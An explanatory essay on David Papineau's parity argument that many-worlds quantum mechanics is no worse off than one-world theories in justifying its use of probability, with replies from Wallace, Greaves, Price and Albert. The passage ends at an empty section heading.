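# David Papineau's "A Fair Deal for Everettians": is probability any worse off in many worlds than in one?

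## Why probability is a problem when every outcome occurs

"A Fair Deal for Everettians" is a 2010 chapter by the philosopher David Papineau about probability in the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics is the physics of atoms, particles and light, and its predictions are mostly probabilities. For example, a physicist calculates that a detector will click in 64% of runs, then performs many runs and counts the clicks. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed an interpretation of the theory in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own course of events. Critics object that the probabilities then have nothing to be probabilities of. Papineau answers that people who believe only one possible outcome occurs cannot justify their use of probability either, so the objection does not count against Everett's followers in particular.

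Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, cite a 2025 survey in which many-worlds was physicists' favourite, by a significant margin, among interpretations that take quantum theory to describe reality. They also call probability in many-worlds "strongly contested".

### Branches and their weights

Electrons have a property that physicists call spin. Measure it along a vertical axis and the result is always either up or down. A physicist can prepare an electron that is certain to come out up, or one that is certain to come out down. She can also prepare a superposition, a state that combines the two, with a number called an amplitude for each part. Take an electron with amplitude 0.8 for up and 0.6 for down:

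0.8 |up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩

The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their size. Here that gives 0.64 for up and 0.36 for down, which add up to 1, as probabilities should.

The parts of a superposition can reinforce or cancel each other, an effect known as interference. Everettians argue that this makes sense only if both parts are physically there. They therefore reject the view that the electron is really up or really down and that 0.64 expresses how sure the physicist can be.

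Now she measures the spin. Older textbooks have two rules for what follows. Until the measurement, the state changes smoothly and deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation. At the measurement it "collapses": it jumps to up or to down, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36. Everett kept the equation and dropped the jump. Suppose the detector reliably displays "up" for an electron that is definitely up, and "down" for one that is definitely down. The equation is linear, which means that a combination of states evolves into the same combination of what each would have become alone. So the measurement must end in this state:

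0.8 |up⟩ |detector displays "up"⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩ |detector displays "down"⟩

The same reasoning applies to the physicist when she looks at the display. One part of the state now contains a physicist who saw "up", the other contains a physicist who saw "down", and nothing in the equation removes either of them.

Decoherence prevents each physicist from noticing the other. The detector and everything near it constantly interact with light and air. This very quickly suppresses the interference between the two parts, and each then develops almost as if the other did not exist. These nearly independent courses of events are the branches. In *Everettian Rationality*, Wallace (2002) defines the weight of a branch as the squared size of its amplitude relative to the state before the split. The weights in the example are 0.64 and 0.36.

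When we measure a second electron in the same state, each branch divides again, giving four sequences of results: up-up with weight 0.4096, up-down and down-up with 0.2304 each, and down-down with 0.1296. Papineau, in *Many Minds are No Worse than One* (1996), describes this branching as a tree. The path from the tip of any branch back to the trunk is a single history of definite results, the kind an experimenter would record in a laboratory notebook.

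Branch weights obey the rules of the probability calculus. They lie between 0 and 1, they sum to 1, and the weight of "at least one up" is the sum of the weights of the sequences that contain an up. As Papineau grants, that is not enough to make them probabilities. The fractions of a farm under wheat, barley and grass obey the same rules, and nobody thinks those fractions are chances.

### The incoherence problem and the quantitative problem

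There are two complaints here, and the literature still uses Wallace's names for them. The first, the *incoherence problem*, is how the result of a measurement can be uncertain at all if every outcome occurs. Before the measurement, a physicist who believes in one world can wonder whether the electron will come out up. An Everettian physicist knows that it will come out up on one branch and down on another. It seems she should then assign probability 1 to each, and if so, it is unclear what the 0.64 is a probability of.

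Blackshaw and Franklin trace the problem to the plurality of outcomes and rightly warn against confusing this with determinism. Physicists often use probabilities in deterministic theories, for instance when they treat a gas as a swarm of molecules that obey Newton's laws. Nobody knows where all the molecules are, and Butterfield explains in *All the Worlds Encoded in the Quantum State of the Cosmos* that the probabilities there concern which exact state the gas is in. The Everettian physicist cannot say the same, because the probability would still be 0.64 even if she knew the complete quantum state and the equation and had unlimited powers of calculation.

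The incoherence problem led some people to change the theory. Papineau recalls that David Albert and Barry Loewer were convinced that an outcome bound to occur on some branch must have a probability of 1, so they added minds that move through the branches at random. There is then a single fact about what a particular mind will see, and chances can apply to it, but few physicists would want the dualism this involves. Others have looked for uncertainty without adding anything to the theory. Wallace describes two such attempts. Simon Saunders holds that someone about to branch should expect to become one of her successors and be unsure which. Lev Vaidman locates the ignorance just after the split, when each successor is on a definite branch but has not yet looked at the display, which philosophers call self-locating uncertainty. Papineau's own account relies on neither kind of uncertainty.

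Even if talk of probability makes sense, the *quantitative problem* remains of why the probabilities should be 0.64 and 0.36. Both outcomes happen, and the physicist who sees "down" is as real as the one who sees "up". It seems natural to give each outcome an equal probability, but then the amplitudes play no role. Butterfield considers ten measurements with two possible results each. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of results occur, and the equal-probability rule assigns 1/1024 to each, whatever state the physicist prepared.

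This would seriously undermine the many-worlds view. In a longer run of the spin experiment, with a thousand electrons, more than 99% of the total falls on sequences with between 450 and 550 ups if every sequence counts equally, but on those with between 590 and 690 if sequences count by weight. Quantum mechanics predicts about 640, and laboratories find frequencies that agree with the Born rule. An Everettian who accepted equal shares would have to say that practically all observers get results that conflict with quantum mechanics, and that the results in our own physics journals are a rare exception.

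Butterfield reports a good reply to the idea that each branch should get an equal share of the probability. Decoherence produces trillions of branches, rather than one for each of the two readings on the display. It does so for reasons unrelated to those readings, and the number of branches depends on where one draws the line between a system and its surroundings. There is therefore no correct number of branches among which to divide the probability. This defeats branch counting, but a stubborn critic can still stipulate half for "up" and half for "down" without counting branches. Defeating one rival also does not establish the Born rule, which Wallace and others have tried to derive from principles of rational choice.

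An answer to one of these problems need not help with the other. Vaidman's physicist, who hasn't yet looked at the display, has something to be ignorant about, but that alone doesn't explain why she should be 64% confident of "up". Conversely, someone could show that she ought to plan for her successors in the ratio 64 to 36 without settling whether she is uncertain of anything. Blackshaw and Franklin find a wide range of answers still under discussion. They think it unclear whether this variety should embarrass Everettians, since the answers may be incompatible, or comfort them, since one of the answers may be right.

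### What an objective chance has to do

Whether branch weights can be objective chances depends on what chances are required to do. Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, lists three requirements: statistics measure chance, though only with high chance and never with certainty; chance guides credence, a person's degree of belief; and chancy events are uncertain before they happen. A one-world theory with indeterministic laws automatically meets the third, because the future is open and people cannot predict it. Everettians need an argument that their theory meets it too, and Saunders devotes most of his effort to giving one. He counts Papineau among the supporters of the many-worlds view who think it should rest on statistics and rational choice and give up on uncertainty.

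The standard statement of how chance guides belief comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. He called it the Principal Principle:

C(A | X & E) = x

C is any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the degrees of belief a reasonable person might have before seeing any evidence. A is an event, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at that time. The vertical bar means "given". So a person who knows that the chance of "up" is 0.64, and has no news of the result, should believe to degree 0.64 that the electron will come out up.

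Lewis illustrates the restriction to admissible evidence with a coin. Someone is certain that the chance of heads on the noon toss is 50%. She then learns that the same coin fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If she is still certain about the chance, her credence in heads should stay at 50%, because past tosses are evidence about the next one only through what they indicate about the chance. But if a reliable witness tells her after noon that the coin fell heads, her credence should rise to nearly 100%. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears directly on the outcome. If she is unsure of the chance, she should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. With credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35% and 51% that it is 80%, her credence in heads should be 62%.

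Lewis thought the principle captured "all we know about chance". He argued for it by asking his readers whether they agreed about cases like these, and he admitted that he had not defended his answers.

An Everettian cannot adopt the principle unchanged. On the many-worlds view, "up" is certain to occur, so the physicist's credence that it will occur should be 1, whatever the weight of its branch. Either she must be 64% confident of a different proposition, such as "I shall see 'up'", or the 0.64 must apply to some attitude other than confidence.

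Papineau avoids the choice by asking what people do with a number when they treat it as a probability, and he finds two practices.

The *inferential link* lets us infer probabilities from frequencies. If a result occurs with frequency p in a finite series of trials of the same type, that is evidence that its probability in such trials is close to p. For example, a physicist who does not know how her electrons were prepared, and who gets "up" in 643 of a thousand measurements, concludes that the probability of "up" is near 0.64.

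The "Decision-Theoretical Link", or *decision link*, connects objective probabilities to rational action. A rational agent considers how each available act would affect the objective probabilities of the results she wants, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet costs £6 and pays £10 if the electron comes out up. The bettor gains £4 or loses £6, so her expected gain is 0.64 × £4 − 0.36 × £6 = £0.40, and she should take the bet if money is all she cares about. If the two outcomes had equal shares, she would expect to lose £1 and should refuse. The quantitative problem therefore affects what an Everettian ought to do in everyday decisions.

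Neither definition involves credence. Lewis's principle is about how strongly people should believe that something will happen. The decision link goes straight from the objective number to the choice, and an agent can follow it without being unsure of anything, which is why Papineau can leave uncertainty out.

Branching still seems to threaten both links. Over a thousand measurements, every possible frequency occurs on some branch. On one branch all thousand electrons come out "up", and an observer there who follows the inferential link will wrongly conclude that "up" is nearly certain. The link to decisions seems threatened because the £6 bet is sure to leave one successor richer and another poorer. Papineau has the critic ask why it matters what we do if every act is followed by all of its possible results. He believes that both worries have counterparts in one-world theories, where nobody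 has justified either link.

### How the chapter came about

Papineau first made the case in a 1995 article in the journal *Analysis* on probability and the "many minds" interpretation. His 1996 paper, which defines the two links, was a short reply to Michael Lockwood, who had developed a version of Everett's idea in which an observer's mind divides along with her brain. Papineau still wrote about "minds" then, but his points about probability apply unchanged to branches.

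Two conferences marked the fiftieth anniversary of Everett's paper, one in Oxford and the other at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario. In his talk there on 23 September 2007, *Probabilities and Choices in Many Worlds*, Papineau (2007) said that orthodox thinking about chance, choice and confirmation was "a philosophical mess", and that the many-worlds view does at least as well on all three. Talks from both conferences grew into *Many Worlds?* (2010), edited by Saunders, Jonathan Barrett, Adrian Kent and David Wallace. Papineau's contribution is chapter 7, which some catalogues list as "A Scandal of Probability Theory".

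"A Fair Deal for Everettians" appears in a book with several other chapters on this problem. Saunders defends uncertainty in chapter 6, Wallace gives a proof of the Born rule in chapter 8, and Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold ask in chapter 9 how evidence could bear on a theory in which every outcome occurs. Kent, Albert and Huw Price respond as critics in chapters 10 to 12. In *Worlds Galore?*, a long review of the book, Bacciagaluppi (2013) summarises Papineau as claiming that philosophers understand probability so poorly even in the classical case that Everettians are "not so badly off".

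Papineau's later work on the subject includes *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, a 2023 note on fair lotteries written with Thomas Rowe. It opens with the usual Everettian position on choice, that Everettians should weight possible futures by their squared amplitudes, just as everybody else does. On this view, it makes no difference whether they call these numbers probabilities, intensities or caring measures.

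## Papineau's argument, premise by premise

Papineau does not try to prove that branch weights are probabilities. His argument is a comparison with one-world theories. In the abstract of the 2010 chapter, which the online archive PhilArchive lists, he accuses Everett's critics of "employing a double standard". The argument has five premises:

1. To treat a number as an objective probability is to estimate it from frequencies and to choose acts by it.
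2. Everettians can treat branch weights in both of these ways without contradicting themselves.
3. Nobody who believes in one world has justified estimating chances from frequencies.
4. Nobody who believes in one world has justified choosing acts by their chances.
5. Being ignorant of the outcome does not supply either of the missing justifications.

Therefore, Everettians are no worse placed than anyone else to treat their numbers as probabilities.

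The premises about the two practices come from Papineau's 1996 paper, and Bacciagaluppi reports the premise about ignorance from the 2010 chapter. None of them includes the common-sense idea that only one possible outcome happens. In 1996 Papineau called this idea a "dangler": people believe it, but neither practice depends on it, and no accepted theory of probability explains why it should matter. If someone insisted that it is part of what the word "probability" means, Papineau would reply that this reflects what we are used to, and that unfamiliarity is a poor argument against a physical theory.

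### Estimating a probability from a frequency

Suppose a physicist measures 100 electrons, each with a weight of 0.64 for up. She does not know the weight. She plans to divide the number of ups by 100 and conclude that the weight lies within 0.10 of the result. She will be right if she gets between 54 and 74 ups.

On the many-worlds view, all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results occur. The sequences with 54 to 74 ups have about 97% of the total weight but make up only about 24% of the sequences. Most of the others have close to 50 ups, and the successors who record those will conclude that the weight is about a half. Her method is therefore excellent only if successors with more weight count for more, and she needed a reason to believe that they do.

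In one world, just one of these sequences occurs, and the chance that it has 54 to 74 ups is 97%. This can comfort the physicist only if she already thinks that a 97% chance of something is a good reason to expect it. Papineau points out that the law of large numbers cannot give her this reason. By that law, if the probability of "up" is 0.64, then the frequency in a long run of independent trials will very probably be close to 0.64. But she has to infer an unknown probability from a known frequency, and the law's conclusion is only about what is probable.

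Everett had a version of the law for branches, and Franklin (2024), in *A Challenge for Humean Everettians*, quotes a precise statement of it. However small a margin of error we choose, the total weight of the branches whose frequency of ups is within that margin of the Born value gets as close to 1 as we like after enough measurements. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, stresses that the branches outside the margin still exist but have a low total weight. He thinks Everett wanted only to match the way probability enters classical statistical mechanics, not to derive probability from statistics.

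Statisticians have rules for reasoning from frequencies to probabilities. Papineau mentions three traditions and says that none has won general agreement as a justification. Suppose the physicist gets 64 ups. A follower of Ronald Fisher would reject the hypothesis that the probability of "up" is a half, because 64 or more ups would then have a probability of only about 0.003. A follower of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson would recommend the margin of 0.10 because, whatever the true probability is, the observed frequency has at least about a 95% probability of falling within that margin of it. A Bayesian would compare hypotheses. Sixty-four ups are about 53 times as probable if the probability of "up" is 0.64 as if it is 0.5, so someone who began equally confident of the two should end up 98% confident of 0.64. All of these rules assume that we should be slow to believe hypotheses that would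 make our results very improbable. An Everettian can replace the probabilities with branch weights and get the same numbers.

There might still seem to be a big difference: if there is only one world, the freak sequences will probably never happen, while Everettians believe that somebody sees each of them. Saunders answers that enough trials, or a large enough universe, will produce freak results even in a single world. Some people on Earth have been struck by lightning many times, and they may well suspect that someone is out to get them, but they are simply unlucky.

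This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a theory is in trouble merely because it implies that some observers will be misled. But a one-world physicist can still hope that her experiment will mislead nobody, whereas an Everettian knows that hers will mislead some of her successors. Papineau advises both to infer that the probability is close to the frequency, and to hope they have not drawn an improbable sample. Whether an Everettian is entitled to that hope is disputed. Bacciagaluppi quotes the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, who said in the discussions printed in *Many Worlds?*, "There's no sense in which you're unlucky". Some successor was sure to see each result, and there was never a further fact about which successor the physicist would turn out to be.

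### Choosing by the probabilities

Now suppose that the physicist can pay £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if the next electron comes out up. She will end up £50 richer or £50 poorer, and her expected gain is

0.64 × £50 − 0.36 × £50 = £14

By the decision link, she should buy the ticket. Papineau asks why, since she wants money, and a high chance of money is a different thing. If the electron comes out down, she will get no money despite the 64% chance.

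She cannot answer that the ticket will pay, because it may not. If she answers that it will probably pay, she is only repeating that the chance is high, and the question was why a high chance should lead her to buy it. She might appeal to the long run, since 100 such tickets would bring in about £1,400. But she may only ever buy one, and even 100 tickets would carry a small chance of losing money, so she would again be relying on what is probable.

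Papineau wrote in 1996 that many philosophers had given up trying to justify weighting possible results by their chances, and took it as a "primitive fact" that rational people do so. Saunders, who is much more hopeful about Everettian chance, agrees that theories of chance have rarely explained how chance is linked to rational belief and choice. Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, replies that the difficulty affects only some views of probability, which nobody is obliged to hold.

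If the link needs no further justification in one world, Papineau thinks Everettians may assume it too. The remaining worry is that, for Everettians, every act is followed by all of its possible results. Suppose a second £50 ticket pays £100 if the electron comes out *down*. Each ticket then wins on one branch and loses on another. But each ticket can also win or lose in one world, so a buyer there who considered only what was possible would have no reason to prefer either. She prefers the ticket on "up" because she also considers how probable the results are, which gives that ticket an expected gain of £14 and the other an expected loss of £14. The Everettian makes the same calculation using the weights of the branches.

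David Lewis thought that Everettians had more to explain than everyone else. In a 2001 lecture, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", he called the numbers that quantum mechanics attaches to branches "intensities". He said we all accept that we should match our expectations to the chances. In his view, Everettians also need the principle that we should match our expectations to the intensities, and they cannot derive it from the familiar one because intensities are so unlike chances.

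In his 2003 paper *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau found this complaint puzzling, because Everettians do not believe in chances in addition to intensities. Their principle replaces the old one, so they have one principle to justify, as their opponents do, and both principles lack a justification in exactly the same way. He left open whether Everettians should say that chances have turned out to be intensities or that there are no chances.

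Papineau is right that each side has only one principle. But Lewis could say that the two principles are not equally believable, and the strength of that objection depends on which of those options the Everettian takes. If chances are branch weights, people who successfully relied on chances were relying on weights all along, much as people who drank water before anyone knew its chemistry were drinking H₂O. If there are no chances, the Everettian is proposing a new rule for a newly discovered quantity, and it is less clear why the success of the old rule should count in favour of the new one.

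### Whether ignorance helps

In his 2007 talk, Papineau accepted that in many worlds "quantum chanciness engenders no uncertainty". According to Bacciagaluppi, Papineau argues in the chapter that ignorance of the outcome wouldn't help even in the classical case, so Everettians can easily do without it.

The ticket illustrates why someone might think so. A one-world buyer does not know how the electron will come out, but that alone gives her no reason to be 64% confident of "up", since she would be equally in the dark if the chance were 36%. To get to 64% she needs the Principal Principle, and she has no better justification for that than she had for the decision link. Even if we grant her the 64%, she still needs a reason to go by the £14 average when deciding whether to buy, because the ticket will either gain or lose her £50.

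Papineau had made a related point against Lockwood, who supposed that each person has infinitely many minds, with a natural measure over them, and that each experience is a random sample from those minds. Papineau objected that random sampling already presupposes probability. Even with infinitely many minds, Lockwood would still have to explain why the measure over them was a measure of probability.

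Saunders gives an argument that supports Papineau here, although he uses it to defend uncertainty. Suppose someone knows that she will be ruined on one branch and fine on another. Anything she does before the measurement affects both branches, and preparations that suit one perfectly will suit the other badly. She should therefore move some resources from the good branch to the bad one, for instance by buying insurance, as people do when they do not know whether ruin is coming. For Saunders, this inability to prepare for just one outcome is a kind of uncertainty, even in someone who knows everything there is to know. The argument gives an Everettian a reason to insure that does not depend on ignorance of the facts, though she still needs the weights to decide how much insurance to buy.

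Ignorance may still be the reason a decision rule is needed at all. A one-world buyer needs a rule for averaging possible results because she does not know which one she will get, and once she knows, she ignores the chances. The Everettian knows all the results in advance and has to weight them anyway. Price therefore thinks Everettians have a problem even before probability comes in, because it is unclear whether anything like decision under uncertainty makes sense in many worlds. The ticket example shows only that ignorance is not enough to justify the decision link, not that the link would make sense without it.

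### The claim that Everettians are better off

In the title of his 1996 paper, Papineau claims only that many minds are "no worse" than one, but he already believed something stronger. When a critic took him to think that risky choices are equally puzzling on both views, he replied in his 2003 paper that he thought they were "much less puzzling" in many worlds, a point he had mentioned in passing in 1995 and developed at length in 1997. In the abstract of *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), he writes that Everettian metaphysics accounts for probability "rather better than orthodox metaphysics does", and in the abstract of the 2010 chapter, he writes that orthodox metaphysics has "even worse problems".

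Bacciagaluppi gives the reason in a footnote: Everettians do not have to explain why maximising expected utility is a rational strategy for someone who wants gains in a single actual world. In one world, the ticket's £14 is an average of something that will happen and something that will not. The buyer wants to do well in the world that becomes actual, but the quantity she is supposed to maximise also depends on what would have happened if the electron had come out the other way. In many worlds both results are actual, and the £14 is a weighted average of what her successors really get. If she cares about all of them in proportion to their weights, buying the ticket is certain to get her what she wants, whereas in one world she could make a good bet and still lose.

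The Everettian's reason to buy depends on her caring about her successors "in proportion to their weights". If she cared equally about the one who sees "up" and the one who sees "down", the average would be £0 and she would have no reason to buy. The one-world buyer has to explain why an average should guide her at all. The Everettian can explain this more easily, but she still has to explain why she should use this particular average, which is the quantitative problem. She also has to explain why an average is the right thing to want, since no successor receives £14; one gains £50 and another loses £50. When a government makes some people richer and others poorer, we do not usually think that the average settles whether it acted well.

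So the stronger claim seems half right. Choice in one world raises a real puzzle that does not arise in the same form in many worlds, where the questions are instead about how to weigh successors against each other. Someone who finds those questions easier than the puzzle will think Everettians are better off.

### Chances as a summary of what happens

The weakest premise is probably that nobody can justify following chances in one world. How plausible it is depends on what chances are. Papineau, as Bacciagaluppi notes, thinks of them as propensities. A propensity is a physical set-up's tendency to produce a certain result, and the set-up has it in every trial, whatever the result. An electron with a propensity of 0.64 to come out up may come out down, and so may every other electron ever prepared that way. If chances guarantee so little about what happens, it is hard to see why people who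 care about what happens should follow them.

Lewis tied chances much more closely to events. His best-system account starts with a complete list of everything that ever happens, past and future. The laws of nature are the summary of that list that best combines being simple with being informative, and a chance is nothing more than its place in that summary. If about 64% of electrons prepared in a certain way come out up, in no discernible order, the best summary will probably assign each a 0.64 chance of coming out up.

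This gives believers in one world more to say. If the chance is 0.64, then roughly 64% of such electrons come out up. If people bought a £50 ticket on every one of them, they would gain about £14 per ticket. That gain would follow from what a chance is, instead of being merely probable. It is also easier to see why frequencies are evidence of chances, since the frequencies largely determine what the chances are.

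The account leaves it unclear why someone who gains or loses £50 on a single ticket should care about the average over everybody else's tickets. Saunders adds that it runs into a problem called "undermining". Suppose that history contains only 1,000 of these measurements and that the first 500 produce 320 ups. If the chance is 0.64, there is a tiny but positive chance that all the remaining electrons come out down. The total would then be 320 ups in 1,000, and the best summary would not have given a chance of 0.64. By the Principal Principle, someone who knows that the chance is 0.64 should have a little credence in that future, yet logically she should have none, because that future is inconsistent with a chance of 0.64. This contradiction had worried Lewis for years before he amended the principle in 1994 to remove it.

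Everettians cannot easily borrow Lewis's account, because the best summary of events would be very different on some branches. On one branch, for example, every electron ever measured comes out up. Franklin reports that Papineau and Wallace rule out accounts like Lewis's for this reason. Isaac Wilhelm has tried to defend such accounts by giving each branch its own chances, which depend on that branch's whole history.

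Franklin argues that this cannot work. Two physicists could be on branches that are exactly alike until today and very different afterwards. On Wilhelm's account they have different chances now, because their futures differ. But they are physically identical now, so unless some form of dualism is true they have the same beliefs, and those beliefs cannot match both sets of chances. Neither physicist could find out which chances were hers. A more traditional Everettian can tell both of them to go by the branch weights, and give the same advice to an observer who has seen only "up" results from electrons with equal weights for up and down.

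Franklin's argument seems right, but it gives only Everettians a reason to reject the best-system account. Someone who believes in one world has no deviant branches to explain and can keep the account. Papineau's argument therefore works best against people who share his view of chances as propensities. Against a follower of Lewis, he has to rely on the case of the single ticket, where the two sides look rather similar. The follower of Lewis can point to an average over many tickets, most of which belong to other people, and the Everettian can point to an average over the buyer's own successors.

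### How far parity can take Everettians

If every premise is true, nobody can reject the many-worlds view for failing to justify its use of probability while accepting one-world theories that fail in the same way. But the argument does not show that Everettians have justified their use of probability. A sceptic about objective chance could accept all of it and conclude that the failure counts against both views. And if somebody found a good reason for following chances in one world, and that reason depended on there being only one actual outcome, Everettians would be worse off again.

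Many Everettians want more than parity and hope to derive the Born rule. In *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms* (2026), Steeger and Read describe the state of these efforts as "rocky". The Everettians they discuss agree that the values of chances should come from principles about uncertain or partial belief, but disagree about how to derive them. Critics maintain that every such derivation is circular. Papineau's argument does not need any of the derivations to succeed. Even if they all fail, an Everettian can still ask why her critics are so confident about following chances in one world.

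## Replies from Wallace, Greaves, Price and Albert

Papineau asks only that critics hold everyone to the same standard. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) makes the much stronger claim that a rational person who accepts many worlds must bet according to the branch weights. The physicist David Deutsch gave an informal argument for this in 1999, and philosophers call the rigorous version the Deutsch-Wallace theorem.

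Wallace also makes the parity point, though he does not cite Papineau. The axioms of ordinary decision theory allow someone to be 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads, so most theorists simply add a rule that credence should follow known chances. Wallace asks why Everettians should have to justify their rule if these theorists can't justify theirs, but he still tries to justify the Everettian one.

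### Swapping the prizes

Take an electron with equal amplitudes for up and down, and two bets with the same prize. Bet A pays on "up" and bet B pays on "down":

A: √½ |up⟩ |prize⟩ + √½ |down⟩ |no prize⟩

B: √½ |up⟩ |no prize⟩ + √½ |down⟩ |prize⟩

If each successor then erases the record of the electron's measurement, so that only the prize or its absence remains, both bets lead to exactly the same physical state, with a prize in one branch of weight ½ and no prize in another of weight ½. The bettor should value that state equally, whichever bet led to it. Her successors don't mind erasing the record, since it doesn't affect their winnings, and if none of them minds, she has no reason to mind either. So she should be indifferent between A and B.

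With weights of 0.64 and 0.36, the swap would produce a different state. But the successor who sees "up" can make a further measurement with 16 equally weighted results, and the one who sees "down" can make one with 9 such results. This gives 25 branches of weight 0.04 each, and a bet on "up" pays out in 16 of them. By extending this reasoning, Wallace proves that anyone who satisfies his axioms ranks acts by their expected utility, calculated with the branch weights.

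People who count branches violate the axioms. They give a prize on "up" a share of ½ when there are two branches. If the winner then makes another two-way measurement, the prize is on two of three branches and its share rises to ⅔, although nobody has gained anything.

Wallace thinks one-world theories cannot use this kind of symmetry argument. Since the seventeenth century people have called the faces of a die equally probable because the die is symmetrical. But a die lands on only one face, and if the laws are deterministic, something about the throw must have favoured that face. We then need a probability distribution over throws, which assumes the probability we were trying to derive. On the many-worlds view every possible result occurs, so nothing has to break the symmetry.

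That would give Everettians an advantage. However, Steeger (2022), in *One world is (probably) just as good as many*, applies the theorem to the de Broglie–Bohm pilot-wave theory, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions, and each measurement has one result. If this works, both sides can use the theorem, which restores the parity Papineau argued for.

### Whether Papineau needs the proof

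Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, deny that the theorem justifies Lewis's Principal Principle. They question whether objective chances exist at all, beyond fairly stable frequencies. Physicists get the half-life of carbon-14, for example, by compiling decay frequencies from several laboratories. Someone who shares these doubts could accept the proof and still deny that branch weights are chances. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, still identifies objective probabilities with branch weights, but he now says only that this "offers the possibility" of deriving the Principal Principle from weaker assumptions than one-world theories need.

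Other critics suspect that the proof is circular. It starts with branches, which decoherence produces by making the interference between them very small. These critics doubt that we may neglect small amplitudes unless we already think they are improbable. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, raises this worry and denies that the theorem shows Born-rule betting to be rational. In a promising answer, Steeger and Read argue that Everettians can identify isolated branches using only chances of 0 and 1, then use the symmetries of those branches to derive the values in between.

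Steeger and Read also discuss an example that helps Papineau. A factory makes cubic boxes with sides between 4 and 5 cm, and we know nothing else about them. If we spread our confidence evenly over the possible lengths, we should estimate a side of 4.5 cm, but if we spread it evenly over the possible areas of a face, we should estimate 20.5 cm², and no cube has both measurements. Ignorance alone gives us no reason to prefer either method, though facts about how the factory cuts its materials might.

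In July 2007, Papineau commented on the Oxford talk behind Albert's chapter *Probability in the Everett picture* (2010). In the published record, *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007), he suspects that the proof fails but says that Everettians are better off regardless. He imagines a dedicated gambler, already rich, who wants only to make good bets. She has what she wants as soon as she places a good bet, unlike someone who bets for the money. Papineau thinks a well-informed Everettian resembles her. Albert replied that of course things get easier if you say you were never after the money.

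### Caring about branches

Like Papineau, Greaves does without uncertainty. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Greaves (2004) discusses Deutsch's argument, not Papineau's, but she offers Everettians an interpretation of the weights. She calls them a caring measure, meaning that they measure how much a physicist should care about each of her successors, 0.64 for the one who sees "up" and 0.36 for the one who sees "down".

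One might object that what people care about is up to them. Papineau replied in Oxford that one kind of caring, wanting, is a matter of taste, while the kind that replaces expectation is supposed to respond to features of the world.

Albert tests the idea with a "fatness rule" that he does not mean anyone to follow. The rule multiplies the weight of each branch by your mass there, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If "up" and "down" have equal weights, and the successor who sees "up" has a mass of 60 kg and the other 90 kg, then under this rule you should care about them in the ratio 40 to 60, because there is more of you on the second branch. Someone who follows the rule need not like being heavy. Suppose we offer her two buttons, with no branching involved, one of which will make her fat and the other thin. If she is indifferent between them, then she uses mass to weight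 the branches, not because she wants more of it.

Wallace replies that the fatness rule puts people in conflict with their own successors. The bettor doesn't mind whether she diets, but she wants the successor who wins to gain weight and the one who loses to slim, because that makes the win count for more. The successors have no such wish, so she has a motive to hire minders to control what they eat. Because branching happens constantly, these conflicts would be everywhere, and nobody could carry out a plan. Papineau treats the decision link as primitive, but he can use this reply without accepting the whole theorem, because even a primitive rule must be one people can follow in practice.

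### Preferences about all one's successors

Price criticises Papineau by name, but he is responding to the 1996 paper, not the 2010 chapter. He thinks Papineau exaggerates the difficulty with probability in one world and underestimates it in many worlds.

For the one-world case, Price imagines people who draw blue lines on their maps where they find water. Nobody has to explain why they follow the blue lines when they are thirsty, because that is what the lines are for. He thinks of probabilities as marks on a map for people who must decide without knowing what will happen, so he sees no gap between probability and choice. This explains why people act on the numbers they have marked, but not why they should write 0.64 next to "up" instead of 0.36, which is still a good question to ask someone who believes in objective chances.

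His point about many worlds is harder to answer. He imagines that a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach, and that surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of his left. The operation carries small risks, which he would accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is now much less happy about the operation, and putting the other ward on a branch of very low weight doesn't seem to help.

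If there is only one world, we discount the victims of an unlikely accident because we are confident there will be none. An Everettian can't discount her unlucky successors for this reason, since she is certain they will exist. She may therefore care about how good things are spread among her successors, as well as how much each of them gets. Price compares her to a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. No child is worse off under the second will, yet many of us would think it unjust. Greaves has objected that the successors, unlike the children, are all the agent herself. Price replies that decision theory has never been limited to the agent's own welfare, since we can make choices for the sake of other people.

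Wallace answers that an agent with such concerns can change her utilities and leave the weights alone. Take the £50 ticket that pays £100 on "up". If a pound lost is twice as bad for her as a pound gained is good, her expected utility is

0.64 × 50 − 0.36 × 100 = −4

and she will refuse the ticket despite its average gain of £14. This would not satisfy someone who refuses ever to harm a successor, however low the weight of the branch. Such a person violates the axioms, but she also couldn't live by her own principle, because some low-weight successor comes to grief whatever she does.

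The seven children are a more serious problem. If each is on a different branch and would rather have more money, the second will has the higher expected utility, whatever the branch weights. A parent who prefers the first could say that $1,000 is worth less to a child whose siblings got more. But as Wallace says of a similar case, decision theory could not get started if the value of every reward depended on the circumstances in which it arose. By his axioms, the parent is irrational because she overrides what her successors would choose for themselves. Price would say that she has a preference about the whole group, and that rationality does not dictate preferences.

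Price seems right about this, and his point damages the parity argument. An Everettian who cares about each successor separately, in proportion to weight, is still as well placed as a one-world bettor. But unlike the one-world bettor, she has many real successors to be fair to, which gives her a reason to depart from the decision link.

### Learning from experiments

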